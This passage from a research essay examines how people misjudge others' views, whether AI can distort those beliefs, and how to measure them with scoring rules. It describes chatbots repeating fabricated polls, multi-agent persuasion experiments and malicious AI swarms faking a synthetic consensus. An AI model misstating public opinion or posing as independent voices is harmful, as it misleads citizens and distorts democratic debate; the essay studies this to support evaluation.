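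The students' mistake may also have been too small to matter much. The Princeton students in Schroeder and Prentice's survey, for example, thought their peers were only somewhat more comfortable with drinking than they were. Someone who discovers that her classmates are slightly less keen on drinking than she thought has little reason to drink less, especially if she enjoys it.

### Climate change in 11 countries

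Misperceptions can vary greatly in size between countries. In the survey reported in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, 3,653 adults in 11 countries estimated what percentage of their compatriots consider climate change at least partly human-caused. People underestimated the figure in every country, by 20.8 percentage points in Brazil (an average guess of 67% against a true figure of 88%) but only 7.5 in Indonesia (64% against 71%).

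Errors are larger when people estimate how many others would give money to fight climate change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69% of people worldwide would give 1% of their income, but that people think only 43% would. Across 55 of the countries surveyed, the gap ranged from 11 percentage points in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

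Suppose a chatbot told people that 70% of their compatriots consider climate change at least partly human-caused, and they believed it. The average estimate of that share would rise from 63% in Thailand and fall from 74% in China. A message that raises estimates when evaluated in one country could therefore lower them in another.

The 11-country study also tested a correction. All participants saw a reminder of their own estimate, and a random half also saw the true figure for their country. Among people who accepted that climate change is at least partly human-caused, seeing the true figure had no effect on their willingness to change how they live, their support for government action or their confidence that their compatriots could prevent the damage together. It may have made them slightly more willing to give their opinion to strangers (by 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range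 of −0.02 to 0.11).

Participants may not have believed the figure, but in a follow-up with 219 people in Brazil, those who saw it gave estimates 10.8 points higher than those who didn't. If people elsewhere reacted similarly, the figure changed their estimates without changing their intentions.

A more likely problem is that the correction addressed the wrong belief. People learned what others think about the causes of climate change, but most of the outcomes concerned what they would do about it. The correction didn't clearly change people's estimates of how many compatriots would alter their lifestyles (a difference of 1.5 points) or want government action (1.4 points). The Saudi chart showed men what others thought about the decision they were making. An evaluator who wants to predict whether people will harass a minority should therefore ask them how many others they think would object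 to harassment, since a question about general attitudes to the minority might not measure the relevant belief.

### The pattern across 81 papers

In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) combined results from 81 papers, mostly in economics, covering 434 perceptions and more than a million observations. Bursztyn also co-wrote the Saudi and Pittsburgh studies. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this generous standard, most respondents were correct on only a fifth of the perceptions.

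People were more accurate about their own groups than about other groups. They also tended to assume that members of their own group shared their views and that other groups held the opposite ones. Because of this projection, an AI system that makes a Democrat more favourable to a policy may also raise her estimate of support among Democrats and lower her estimate of support among Republicans.

Corrections usually changed what people believed about others. In about 40% of the studies that measured the truth, corrections moved people's estimates at least halfway towards it. Only one study in the review found a change in the unintended direction. Stories and training seemed to work better than statistics, although the review had only six studies of that kind.

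The effects on behaviour were less consistent. To compare them, Bursztyn and Yang used a "persuasion rate", which is roughly the share of people who changed their behaviour out of those who could have:

persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who took the action, eT and eC are the shares who received the information, and y0 is the share who would have acted anyway. In Riyadh, everyone in the treatment group saw the chart and nobody in the control group did, so eT − eC is 1. For sign-ups, the rate is 100 × (0.320 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235), or about 11%. It is also about 11% for wives' job applications months later, but only 2% for their employment.

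Across the studies, rates ranged from zero to around 50%, and about a third were above 10%. Nearly all of the rates above 10% came from studies that measured behaviour straight after the correction. Many of the studies that measured it later found rates close to zero. The subject matter may explain some of the difference, since the studies with later measurements were more often about politics. But people may also forget what they learned, or find other reasons to carry on as before. For example, someone who learns that immigrants commit fewer crimes than he thought can still oppose immigration because he thinks immigrants take jobs.

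The review doesn't test perceived norms alone. It also covers perceptions of facts about other people, such as how many immigrants live in a country, and learning the size of a group doesn't show someone what their neighbours will tolerate. The review is better evidence that changing people's beliefs about others doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour.

### Why some corrections work better than others

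The table compares the main cases.

| Behaviour | Who might find out | Whose views people learned about | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a wife up for job advertisements | Neighbours, if she took a job | Men from the same area | 8.5 points more sign-ups |
| Donating to an anti-immigration group publicly | Other local participants | Local voters | 13 points more donations |
| Donating to the same group privately | Nobody | Local voters | No clear effect |
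| Drinking at university | Friends and other students | Other students | Small or none |
| Changing one's lifestyle for the climate | Sometimes family or neighbours | Fellow citizens | None |

The evidence is best on whether others can see the act, because the Pittsburgh experiment randomly varied visibility and kept everything else the same. But visibility can't be sufficient, because students drink in front of one another and correcting their perceptions of the norm still had little effect.

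Fear of punishment may explain that difference. A Saudi husband who thinks most men disapprove of working wives has reason to worry about his reputation, and so did a donor in Pittsburgh who thought his neighbours had voted for Clinton. Few people expect their neighbours to shun them for flying less or ordering a soft drink. The one climate outcome that may have changed was willingness to voice an opinion to strangers, who could react badly. But none of these experiments varied the threat of punishment separately from visibility, so this explanation rests on comparing very different studies.

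The evidence is mixed on whether corrections work better when the misperception is larger. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude from earlier research that they tend to. The Saudi results fit this, since a correction one standard deviation larger raised sign-ups by about 7 percentage points. But Brazilians' error about climate change was nearly three times that of Indonesians, yet the effects of the correction hardly varied between countries. A large error leaves room for beliefs to change, but people must also have a reason to act on the new belief.

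In the successful studies, the reference group's disapproval could have consequences for the person deciding. Caring about the group also isn't enough. Participants in the climate study rated their identification with their country at an average of 8.9 out of 10, yet learning what their compatriots believed made almost no difference. In Riyadh, the chart had similar effects on men who knew many of the others in the room and men who knew few, and the Saudi job-seekers responded to a national poll of men they had never met.

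People must also already want to act differently. Most of the Saudi men supported women working, and 30% of the Pittsburgh participants would donate in private. As in Kuran's theory of revolutions, learning what others think seems to lead people to act on wishes they had kept to themselves. Drinkers who like drinking and drivers who need their cars have no such hidden wish to change.

### Harms for which perceived norms would add information

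On this evidence, a question about perceived norms would be most useful for harms that people commit openly and that some already want to commit. Examples are abusing members of a minority in the street, refusing to serve them, and calling for their expulsion under one's own name. If an AI system persuaded people that their neighbours would tolerate such acts, the acts could become more common even if nobody became more prejudiced. The threshold models suggest that each act could then encourage more by making such behaviour look more widely tolerated.

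The same question would help with harms that depend on people keeping quiet. Employees who disapprove of harassment may still not report a colleague for it because they expect to lose friends, and a survey of their own attitudes would miss this. The evidence for this use is less direct, because the Saudi and Pittsburgh experiments measured whether people took an action, not whether they spoke up against someone else's.

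Measuring perceived norms would add less to evaluations of secret voting, private spending or decisions about one's own health. In Pittsburgh, private donations didn't respond to a 9.5-point change in perceived norms. For these outcomes, evaluators would do better to spend the time measuring attitudes and actions more precisely.

The Pittsburgh researchers detected the effect by counting public donations, without asking about norms. Evaluators should also observe public acts where they can do so safely. But they can't ethically stage assaults or refusals of service, and the private donations suggest that a harmless substitute performed in private may not show the effect at all. In those cases, asking people what others would tolerate is one of the few ways left to detect the risk.

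## Whether AI can change what people think others believe

An AI system could give someone a false idea of what other people believe in at least three ways. A chatbot could misstate what most people think, several AI agents in one conversation could appear to agree, or many artificial accounts could pass as members of the public. Researchers have tested versions of all three on human participants, but mostly to measure whether other people's apparent opinions changed the participants' own.

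### A chatbot that reports what most people think

Other people's opinions were a persuasion tactic in both the 2025 instruction to show that others agree and Google DeepMind's tally of conformity pressure, but neither shows what participants came to think other people believed.

People also read AI-written accounts of public debates outside conversations with AI. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* reports a 2025 experiment in which 2,004 participants saw mock search results on four debated topics, with or without an AI-generated summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than those who saw none did. Some may have taken the summary as a sign of what sensible people generally think, but questions about their own views can't show whether they did.

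A chatbot can also mislead people about public opinion without anyone instructing it to, by repeating false figures. In August 2026, a previously unknown American firm called Median Strategies admitted inventing its polls. ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026) counts at least three, on the races for governor in Wisconsin and Nevada and for mayor of Los Angeles. The Los Angeles poll gave Mayor Karen Bass a lead of about 12 points, and she cited it as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum. Median described the polls as a social experiment on how unverified polling information spreads. The New York Times and other major poll aggregators had left them out. The Times did so because Median hadn't given basic information such as who ran the firm.

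*Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) presents the Median polls as part of a flood of synthetic and fabricated content that AI has made cheaper to produce. It doesn't report that AI produced the polls, and people could invent polling numbers long before chatbots existed. The case is relevant because a poll directly states what other people think, so a false one can distort second-order beliefs without arguing for anything.

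The second firm, Wedgewood Polls, saw its polls spread further before it admitted in October that it had fabricated data. Several major aggregators had included the polls, which then reached AI systems. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, searched 151,872 answers that seven AI and search platforms had given to common questions about the midterm elections. It found 869 that quoted a Wedgewood poll, covering 15 of the 63 races. Microsoft's Copilot gave 298 of them, ChatGPT 258, Claude 147 and Gemini 13. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 such answers presented the fake poll as the latest survey, and none that the group reviewed questioned the pollster.

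The 869 answers show that a chatbot can give false information about public opinion, with a respectable-looking source attached, when neither its developer nor its user wants it to. They are under 0.6% of the total and came from the group's own test questions, so they don't show how many voters saw the figures. The group also didn't ask any voters what they believed after seeing them.

It is less clear whether people would believe such a chatbot. The climate study's Brazilian follow-up suggests that a statistic from researchers can change second-order beliefs, but Arias's CD about local opinion had no detectable effect on them. A chatbot that quotes a polling average from a well-known website is probably more like the researchers' statistic, while one that only says "people around here" agree is more like the CD. Evaluators could test both kinds of claim by asking participants after the conversation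 to estimate what others believe.

### Several agents that appear to agree

In Solomon Asch's experiments, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answers. Attempts to reproduce this with robots have had mixed results. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) describe one study in which people didn't significantly conform to robots, another in which they did, and a third in which children conformed but adults tended to resist. They also cite a 2009 study in which participants who faced more one-sided persuaders felt more alienated and were harder to persuade.

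Sasaki and Inaba therefore made the second agent another target of persuasion, alongside the participant. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site to talk about healthy eating with an AI persuader. In three of the four conditions, the second agent, called Yuu, joined the conversation. Yuu always began by doubting the advice. In two of these conditions it came to agree in the third of the five turns, and in the other it never did. Some participants first had a friendly chat with Yuu about another habit, such as sleep or exercise.

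The researchers measured attitudes on a 5-point scale. Beforehand they asked, for example, how often participants ate three meals a day, and afterwards how often they would like to. Someone who already wanted to eat better could therefore show a change without being persuaded, so only the differences between conditions are informative. The table compares each condition with the persuader working alone, and is calculated from the differences that Sasaki and Inaba report.

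| What Yuu did | Friendly chat first | Attitude change compared with persuader alone | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was persuaded | Yes | +0.27 | No |
| Was persuaded | No | −0.16 | No |
| Was never persuaded | Yes | −0.36 | Yes |

After a friendly chat, participants' attitudes changed by 0.63 points more when Yuu, the AI companion, gave in to the persuader than when it held out. Sasaki and Inaba conclude that people conform to an AI companion. But compared with having no companion, a doubtful one made the persuader less effective, while an agreeable one didn't clearly make it more effective. The experiment is therefore better evidence that visible dissent weakens persuasion than that visible agreement strengthens it.

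Participants' acceptance of the advice also jumped in the turn when Yuu gave in. However, they gave those ratings after the conversation, while rereading it, so they already knew that Yuu would give in. This makes the jump weaker evidence of conformity than it seems.

The experiment used another agent's opinion as a tactic and didn't measure perceived norms. Sasaki and Inaba say future research should measure changes in people's awareness of norms. Without such a measure, it isn't clear that Yuu affected participants through conformity. Participants may have found Yuu's reasons convincing, or, as Sasaki and Inaba suggest, Yuu's doubts may have made the advice look unachievable.

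A much smaller study, *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), did treat perceived norms as an outcome. Participants discussed donating to Save the Children with five AI agents, all of which encouraged giving. Half the participants met agents similar to them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, while the other half met agents with randomly chosen, different identities. Before and after the discussion, participants chose how much of their payment to donate, from $0 to $5. The researchers also asked them what the group did, what it thought people should do, and how much pressure they felt to comply.

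| | Similar agents | Different agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the group does (average rating) | 6.21 | 5.31 |
| What the group thinks people should do | 6.50 | 5.35 |
| Pressure to comply with the group | 6.29 | 5.38 |
| Average donation before the discussion | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| Average donation afterwards | $1.04 | $0.38 |
| Participants who increased their donation | 8 of 13 | 4 of 16 |

The study aimed to test whether people respond to a group even when they know it is artificial. People perceived stronger norms and gave more when the agents resembled them. One participant evidently did respond to the group, explaining, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

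With only 29 people, though, the results are fragile. The researchers report that the difference in the last row is statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.07. Feng and colleagues also conclude that talking with the agents increased perceived norms, but the norm ratings they report only compare one kind of agent with the other. Nobody in the study discussed donations without agents, so the ratings can't support that conclusion.

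The bigger problem is that the norm questions used the group in the chat as the reference group. A participant who said that the group favoured donating was right, since all five agents did. To find out whether the agents had distorted her view of society, the researchers would have had to ask her how many real people of her age or occupation give to charity. Without that question, an evaluator can't tell whether a participant was agreeing with the five chatbots out of politeness or now misjudges the people around her.

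### Artificial accounts that pass as a public

If people don't know that an account is artificial, they may treat it as a sample of public opinion. Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl studied this before today's chatbots existed. In *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (2022), they found that political comments made to look like those of ordinary citizens could bias what participants thought the public believed. This is more direct evidence on second-order beliefs than the chatbot experiments provide, but it doesn't show that comments written by AI would have larger effects than those written by people.

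Researchers have since begun to mix people and AI models in the same network. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes experiments on a five-by-five grid, with a person or an AI model in each of the 25 positions. Participants read their neighbours' statements, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them, and then entered a revised response. This response again measures a person's own opinion. But the set-up would suit second-order questions well, because the researchers know what all 25 participants said and could check anyone's guess against those responses.

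The best-known argument about disguised accounts concerns much larger numbers of them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work towards shared goals and adapt to how people respond, with little human oversight. They warn that swarms could create a "synthetic consensus", the appearance that many independent voices in different communities agree. People would then treat the agreement as evidence of what the majority thinks, and perhaps of what is true.

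Much of this is a forecast, and the paper itself calls its routes to harm "conditional claims that may materialize". Most of its evidence concerns individual parts of those routes. AI-written text has changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, and AI has helped propagandists write more without losing credibility. Deepfakes and fabricated news outlets appeared in 2024 election campaigns. A network of pro-Kremlin websites with few human readers appears to exist mainly to get its claims into AI training data. None of these findings shows that artificial accounts have given a population a false idea of what its members believe.

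One piece of evidence in the paper counts against its claim. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues respond that human operators were slow and expensive, limits that AI could remove, and that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. Both points are plausible, but the claim about AI is a prediction.

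They also assert that citizens update their opinions more on peer norms than on evidence. The 2025 chatbot experiments give some reason to doubt this, since facts about a policy changed attitudes more than claims that others supported it did. Reading hundreds of apparently independent comments may be more convincing than hearing one chatbot describe them, so the experiments don't refute the claim. But even if the claim is wrong, a synthetic consensus could do harm, because people who keep their own opinions may still stop voicing them.

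The updating rule from Gavrilets and colleagues shows how this could happen. In a town where 6 residents publicly oppose refusing service to a minority, 2 publicly defend it and the others keep quiet, observed behaviour is (2 − 6) / (2 + 6) = −0.5. Suppose one resident has an attitude of −0.8 and an initial estimate of 0. With the same invented weights as before, 0.1 for projection and 0.3 for learning, her new estimate is −0.08 − 0.15 = −0.23, so she correctly estimates that the town leans against refusal.

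If 16 artificial accounts join those defending refusal, observed behaviour becomes (18 − 6) / (18 + 6) = +0.5, and her estimate becomes −0.08 + 0.15 = +0.07. She now thinks the town leans slightly the other way, although her own attitude is still −0.8. Her mistake is counting the 16 accounts as independent opinions when they reflect the wishes of one operator.

Suspicion would partly protect her. If she gave all 18 defenders half weight because she couldn't tell which were real, observed behaviour would be (9 − 6) / (9 + 6) = +0.2 and her estimate would be −0.02, or roughly neutral. She would no longer be wrong about which side was larger, but she would lose the accurate impression that most people agreed with her. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues similarly warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones.

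Operators don't necessarily need fake accounts. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) documents commercial tools that write political comments for real people to post under their own names. The paper provides evidence that these tools are used, but not that they affect readers.

Fully autonomous AI swarms were still a forecast as of October 2026. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find "no clear evidence" that any are conducting influence operations at scale, and expect teams of people using AI to do so first. They focus on Africa, particularly Mali and Ethiopia. Only 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many a swarm could reach directly. But journalists, politicians and religious leaders are among those most likely to be online, and they could mistake a consensus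 faked by a swarm for national opinion and repeat it on the radio. Listeners would then hear the claim without the clues that might have revealed its source, and would know that others were hearing it too.

This paper proposes "perceived consensus" as a research outcome, alongside polarisation, institutional trust and political participation. It would compare centrally controlled accounts, adaptive agents and mixed teams of humans and AI to find out when artificial participation becomes influential. But the proposal is for simulations, and YS's results suggest that AI agents may conform more than people do. A simulated measure of perceived consensus would therefore need checking against human answers.

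### Little sign of AI persuasion outside experiments

Sceptics accept that AI can persuade people in experiments, as Hackenburg and colleagues found when their AI systems outperformed elite debaters, but doubt that this matters much elsewhere. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds hardly any effect in the 2026 midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost heavily, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have done better than their polls if the advertisements had been changing minds late in the campaign.

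The election result is weak evidence by itself. Many things affect how people vote, polls can be wrong for reasons unrelated to advertising, and the experiments tested conversations, not advertisements made with AI. Tadepalli's figures on attention are more convincing. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. It reported that 1.7% of them replied and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every 1,000 people contacted.

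Influence operations have had the same difficulty. In OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. According to Tadepalli, many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Almost nobody saw the false appearance of agreement that these replies created.

Simon (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He thinks persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Researchers pay participants for their attention, whereas a campaign has to compete for it. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. On these figures, AI is cheaper, but not by enough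 to transform campaigning.

Another objection is specific to perceived norms. Chwe's argument implies that a private chat is a poor way to get people to act together because it creates no common knowledge. It could still discourage them from acting, though. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) stresses that only the user sees what a chatbot says.

Privacy also makes a false claim harder to correct, because neighbours who know better never hear it. The Daily Maverick article describes privacy as a problem for watchdogs, which can't track messages they don't see.

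Users may also pass on what a chatbot tells them in private. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 participants talked with a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion, then had that discussion with another person. Chatbots that expressed an opinion influenced participants' positions and how they communicated in the discussion. If many people in a town prepared with the same chatbot, each could hear its view from several neighbours and mistake this for independent evidence of local opinion. The experiment was too small and short to show this, but private conversations could affect perceived norms in this way without any fake accounts.

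### What the field evidence looked for

Most of this field evidence concerns people's own opinions or votes. The study of Russia's Twitter accounts looked for changes in opinions and turnout, and Tadepalli looks for a swing in election results. He also discusses hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and asks whether anyone has ever changed their mind after reading such a post. Even if nobody has, a reader could have kept her own view but concluded that a surprising number of Americans opposed export controls, and the answer to Tadepalli's question wouldn't show this.

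Votes are also a poor measure of the effects of perceived norms, because they are secret, like the private donations in Pittsburgh. If artificial accounts made a town look more hostile to a minority, the effect would more likely appear in what people said and did in front of others than in the election results.

This reply doesn't address the evidence about attention. A post that nobody reads can't change anyone's vote or their idea of public opinion. When 1% of users see 70% of an operation's material, the other 99% have little reason to revise their beliefs about what their neighbours think. Tadepalli's and Simon's strongest point therefore applies to perceived norms as well as attitudes, at least for operations that have to find their own audience.

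Politicians, news outlets and AI platforms repeated the invented polls. Rothschild reports that Median's Wisconsin poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in the Democratic primary, in line with a wider belief that she was the favourite. Crowley won by half a point. The result doesn't show whether the poll made anyone more certain that Hong would win, since people can expect one candidate to win and vote for another.

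There is one account of fake polls changing what people did. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who withdrew from a US Senate race in July 2026, said Wedgewood's polls had shown a sharp fall in her support. *Wedgewood Polls admits fabricated US polling data*, a UA.News summary of a report in The Guardian, says she described donations then declining, volunteers being devastated and journalists pressing her to drop out. Donors could have given less while liking her as much as ever, simply because they thought other voters had deserted her. But she had an obvious reason to blame the polls, and donors also leave campaigns that are failing for other reasons. Telling these explanations apart would have required asking the donors at the time whom they preferred and whom they thought other voters preferred.

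## How to ask about others' beliefs and pay for accurate answers

A campaign donor can easily say which candidate she prefers. But if an interviewer asks which candidate other voters prefer, she has to work out which voters he means, and she loses nothing by giving the first answer that comes to mind. Careful wording makes clear which voters the question is about. To make people think harder and answer honestly, economists pay them more for guesses that are closer to the truth.

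### Wording the questions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has developed questions for finding out whether a practice depends on what people expect of each other. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, apply them to child marriage. Standard surveys on the subject ask parents what they know, think and do, but typically not what they expect of others, which is also the gap in most persuasion evaluations. In paraphrase, the five basic questions are:

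| What it measures | Question to a father |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | How old was your daughter when she married? |
| Practical reasons | What does a father gain or lose if his daughter marries early? |
| Empirical expectation (what others do) | Of 100 married women aged 18 to 25 in your community, how many married before 18? |
| Personal normative belief (own attitude) | Is it good that some girls marry before 18? |
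| Normative expectation (what others approve of) | Of 100 men aged 40 or over in your community, how many think it is good? |

Suppose a father sees no practical advantage in early marriage and privately thinks it is bad, but believes most families do it and most older men approve. He is probably following a social norm. If he thought early marriage was right whatever anyone else believed, news about his neighbours' opinions would probably have little effect on his choice. Bicchieri and colleagues add that a person can have several of these motives at once, so the answers alone don't show which one drives the behaviour. To find out, researchers have to change people's expectations and see whether their choices change.

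The two questions about other people concern different groups. One is about young married women, because their marriages show what families do, and the other is about older men, because a father may need their approval. For a shop that refuses to serve a minority, evaluators would likewise ask what shopkeepers do and what customers approve of. Bicchieri and colleagues call the people whose actions and opinions matter to someone that person's "reference network". It could include relatives in distant villages and leave out strangers nearby. Before writing the norm questions, evaluators could ask a few people to say whose disapproval would worry them.

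Asking for a number out of 100 gives researchers an answer they can check. One earlier survey asked whether people in the area favoured child marriage, and a respondent who said yes could have meant 51 in 100 or 95. A smaller total, such as 10, may suit people who rarely use percentages. In *Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia*, villagers estimated how many out of 10 people always used a latrine and, in a separate question, how many thought using one was the right thing to do.

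Numerical answers can mislead because people generally overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones, as *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* notes. If residents guess 80% on average when the true figure is 92%, the gap may come from how they handle percentages rather than what they think of their neighbours. This bias matters less in an experiment than in a survey because the treatment and control groups should share it, but it could still make effects look smaller when the true figure is close to 0% or 100%.

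### Asking about tolerance and about others' guesses

Approval and tolerance need separate questions. *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh* treats punishment for breaking a rule as a key sign that the rule is a social norm, but an experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez shows that people can disapprove of something without punishing it. One player proposed how to divide $10, and a second player could accept the proposal or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Only 22% of the second players considered it fair for the proposer to keep $8, yet just 25% rejected that division. Most accepted it without considering it fair, perhaps because rejecting it would have cost them $2.

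The proposers misjudged how second players would respond to the $8 division. When the researchers offered 50 cents for each correct answer, 52% of the proposers predicted that most second players would reject it. The proposers had also guessed that 10% would call it fair, which was much closer to the truth. An evaluator who asked only about approval would have missed the larger error, which was about rejection.

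Researchers can also ask people to guess what others believe most people think. In *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, some participants guessed what share of their partners would cooperate, and the partners then guessed the average of those guesses. Researchers can check the second guess if they have collected the first set. In the invented town where 20 in 100 residents accept refusal of service but the average estimate is 64, the correct answer is 20 for residents' opinions and 64 for their guesses. A resident who gets both right knows that her neighbours overestimate acceptance on average.

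### Paying for guesses that match real answers

Researchers can pay for accuracy only if they know the correct answer, so they usually begin by surveying the reference group. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure norms, describes a two-step procedure that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced in 2009. Participants said whether someone dividing money with a stranger should split it about equally. They then guessed how many others had said yes and earned money if they were right. They earned nothing for their own opinions, because nobody could check those.

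Suppose researchers survey 400 adults in a town and 62% say that refusing to serve a minority is unacceptable. The figure for the whole town could be about 5 points higher or lower, so if the researchers pay people for guessing it accurately, sampling error could affect who gets paid. They can avoid this by asking about the survey itself: *We questioned 400 adults in this town anonymously in May. What percentage said that refusal was unacceptable?* The correct answer is then exactly 62.

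This payment rewards people for predicting what others *said*. If many of the 400 hid their views, a shrewd participant would earn most by predicting those false answers. Charness and colleagues cite work by Diego Aycinena and coauthors suggesting that this is a risk when people have a reason to misreport and participants realise that others had the same reason. The effect in their own test was small and not statistically significant.

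For sensitive subjects, the first survey can protect respondents' privacy with a coin toss. Each person tosses a coin in secret, answers "yes" if it lands tails, and tells the truth if it lands heads. Nobody can tell what an individual's "yes" means, but about half of the people whose true answer is "no" will say so. If 30% say "no", then "no" is the true answer for about 60%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 3 points for a direct question.

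Researchers must also decide what counts as accurate. If they pay only for an exact match, a participant's best strategy is to name the figure she thinks most likely. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the survey figure was 20 and a 40% chance that it was 80, she should answer 20, and the researchers won't learn that she considered 80 quite possible.

### The quadratic scoring rule

A scoring rule can reward near misses. The quadratic rule is:

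pay = a − b(r − x)²

Here *r* is the participant's report and *x* is the true value, both written as fractions (62% is 0.62). She earns *a* if she is exactly right, and *b* sets how quickly her pay falls as the error grows.

She doesn't know x, but she has some idea of which values are likely. Let m be the average of those values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is the expected value of x. Her expected pay is then:

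expected pay = a − b(r − m)² − b × (variance of x)

The variance measures how uncertain she is, and her report affects only the other term, (r − m)². That term is zero when r = m, so her best report is m, the expected value of x. Calculus gives the same answer, because the slope of her expected pay is −2b(r − m), which is positive when r is below m and negative when it is above.

For the participant who has heard two rumours, m is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.44. If a and b are both $10, she earns an average of $9.14 by reporting 44% and $8.56 by reporting 20%.

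But she might not want to maximise her average pay. If she reports 44%, she gets $9.42 if the truth is 20% and $8.70 if it is 80%. If she reports 50%, she gets $9.10 either way. A cautious person may give up 4 cents on average for a certain payment, and the researchers would record 50% for someone who believes 44%. The rule gets honest reports only from people who are indifferent to risk.

The figure of 44 also conceals that this participant thinks the truth is either much lower or much higher. To measure such uncertainty, researchers can ask for a whole distribution. In a version described by Charness and colleagues, participants spread 10 points over the possible answers, giving more points to likelier ones. Their pay is:

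pay = α + 2β × (share of points on the true answer) − β × (sum of the squared shares)

With α and β both at 50 cents, putting all ten points on the right answer earns $1, putting them all on a wrong answer earns nothing, and spreading them evenly over five answers earns 60 cents. How people answer under this rule also depends on their attitudes to risk, and the rule takes longer to explain.

### A chance of a prize instead of a sum of money

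Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed a way round the problem of risk. The formula sets the participant's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount she earns:

chance of the prize = 1 − (r − x)²

A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number. A squared error of 0.09, for example, gives a 91% chance of winning.

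The participant now ends up with either the prize or nothing, whatever she reports. Let U(prize) and U(nothing) be how much she values the two outcomes. Her expected utility is:

U(nothing) + [U(prize) − U(nothing)] × (chance of the prize)

Cautious people and gamblers both do best by maximising their chance of winning the prize, even if they value it differently. By the same algebra as before, that chance is highest when they report the expected value. In the example with two rumours, reporting 44% gives her a 91.4% overall chance of winning, while reporting 50% gives her 91.0%. Reporting 50% no longer gives her any certainty, because she could still win nothing.

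The drawback is that a bad guess costs very little. If the truth is 62% and a participant guesses 45%, her squared error is 0.17² = 0.0289, which lowers her chance of winning the prize from 100% to 97.1%. With a $10 prize, the mistake costs her 29 cents on average. Someone who didn't read the question and left the slider at 50% would have a 98.6% chance of winning.

Researchers could make the rule steeper by multiplying the squared error by 4, which lowers the chance for a guess of 45% to 88.4%. But the chance reaches zero at an error of 50 points, so larger errors carry no further penalty. For participants who think an error above 50 points is possible, the expected value may no longer be the best report.

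### When explaining the rule makes answers worse

Even a rule that rewards honesty in theory may fail if people misunderstand it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule in a task with a known honest answer. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 8 in 10. The students only had to report that chance back, and could win $8.

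The event has two possible outcomes, so x is 1 for red and 0 for blue. One group saw the resulting chances of winning on the screen as they moved a slider.

| Report | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance when red is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% when the true chance is 80% slightly lowers the overall chance of winning. It looks attractive because it adds 15 points to the chance of winning under the less likely outcome and takes only 5 from the chance under the more likely one, but the more likely outcome is four times as likely. Many students made this trade anyway. When they could see these figures, 41.5% of their reports were false, rising to 52.8% when the true chance was not 50%. A second group was told only that honest reporting gave the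 best chance of winning, and 21.7% of their reports were false. A third group saw the figures and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, and 32.5% of their reports were false.

Students who saw the figures tended to err towards 50%, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their errors. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the bias by reanalysing the original data.

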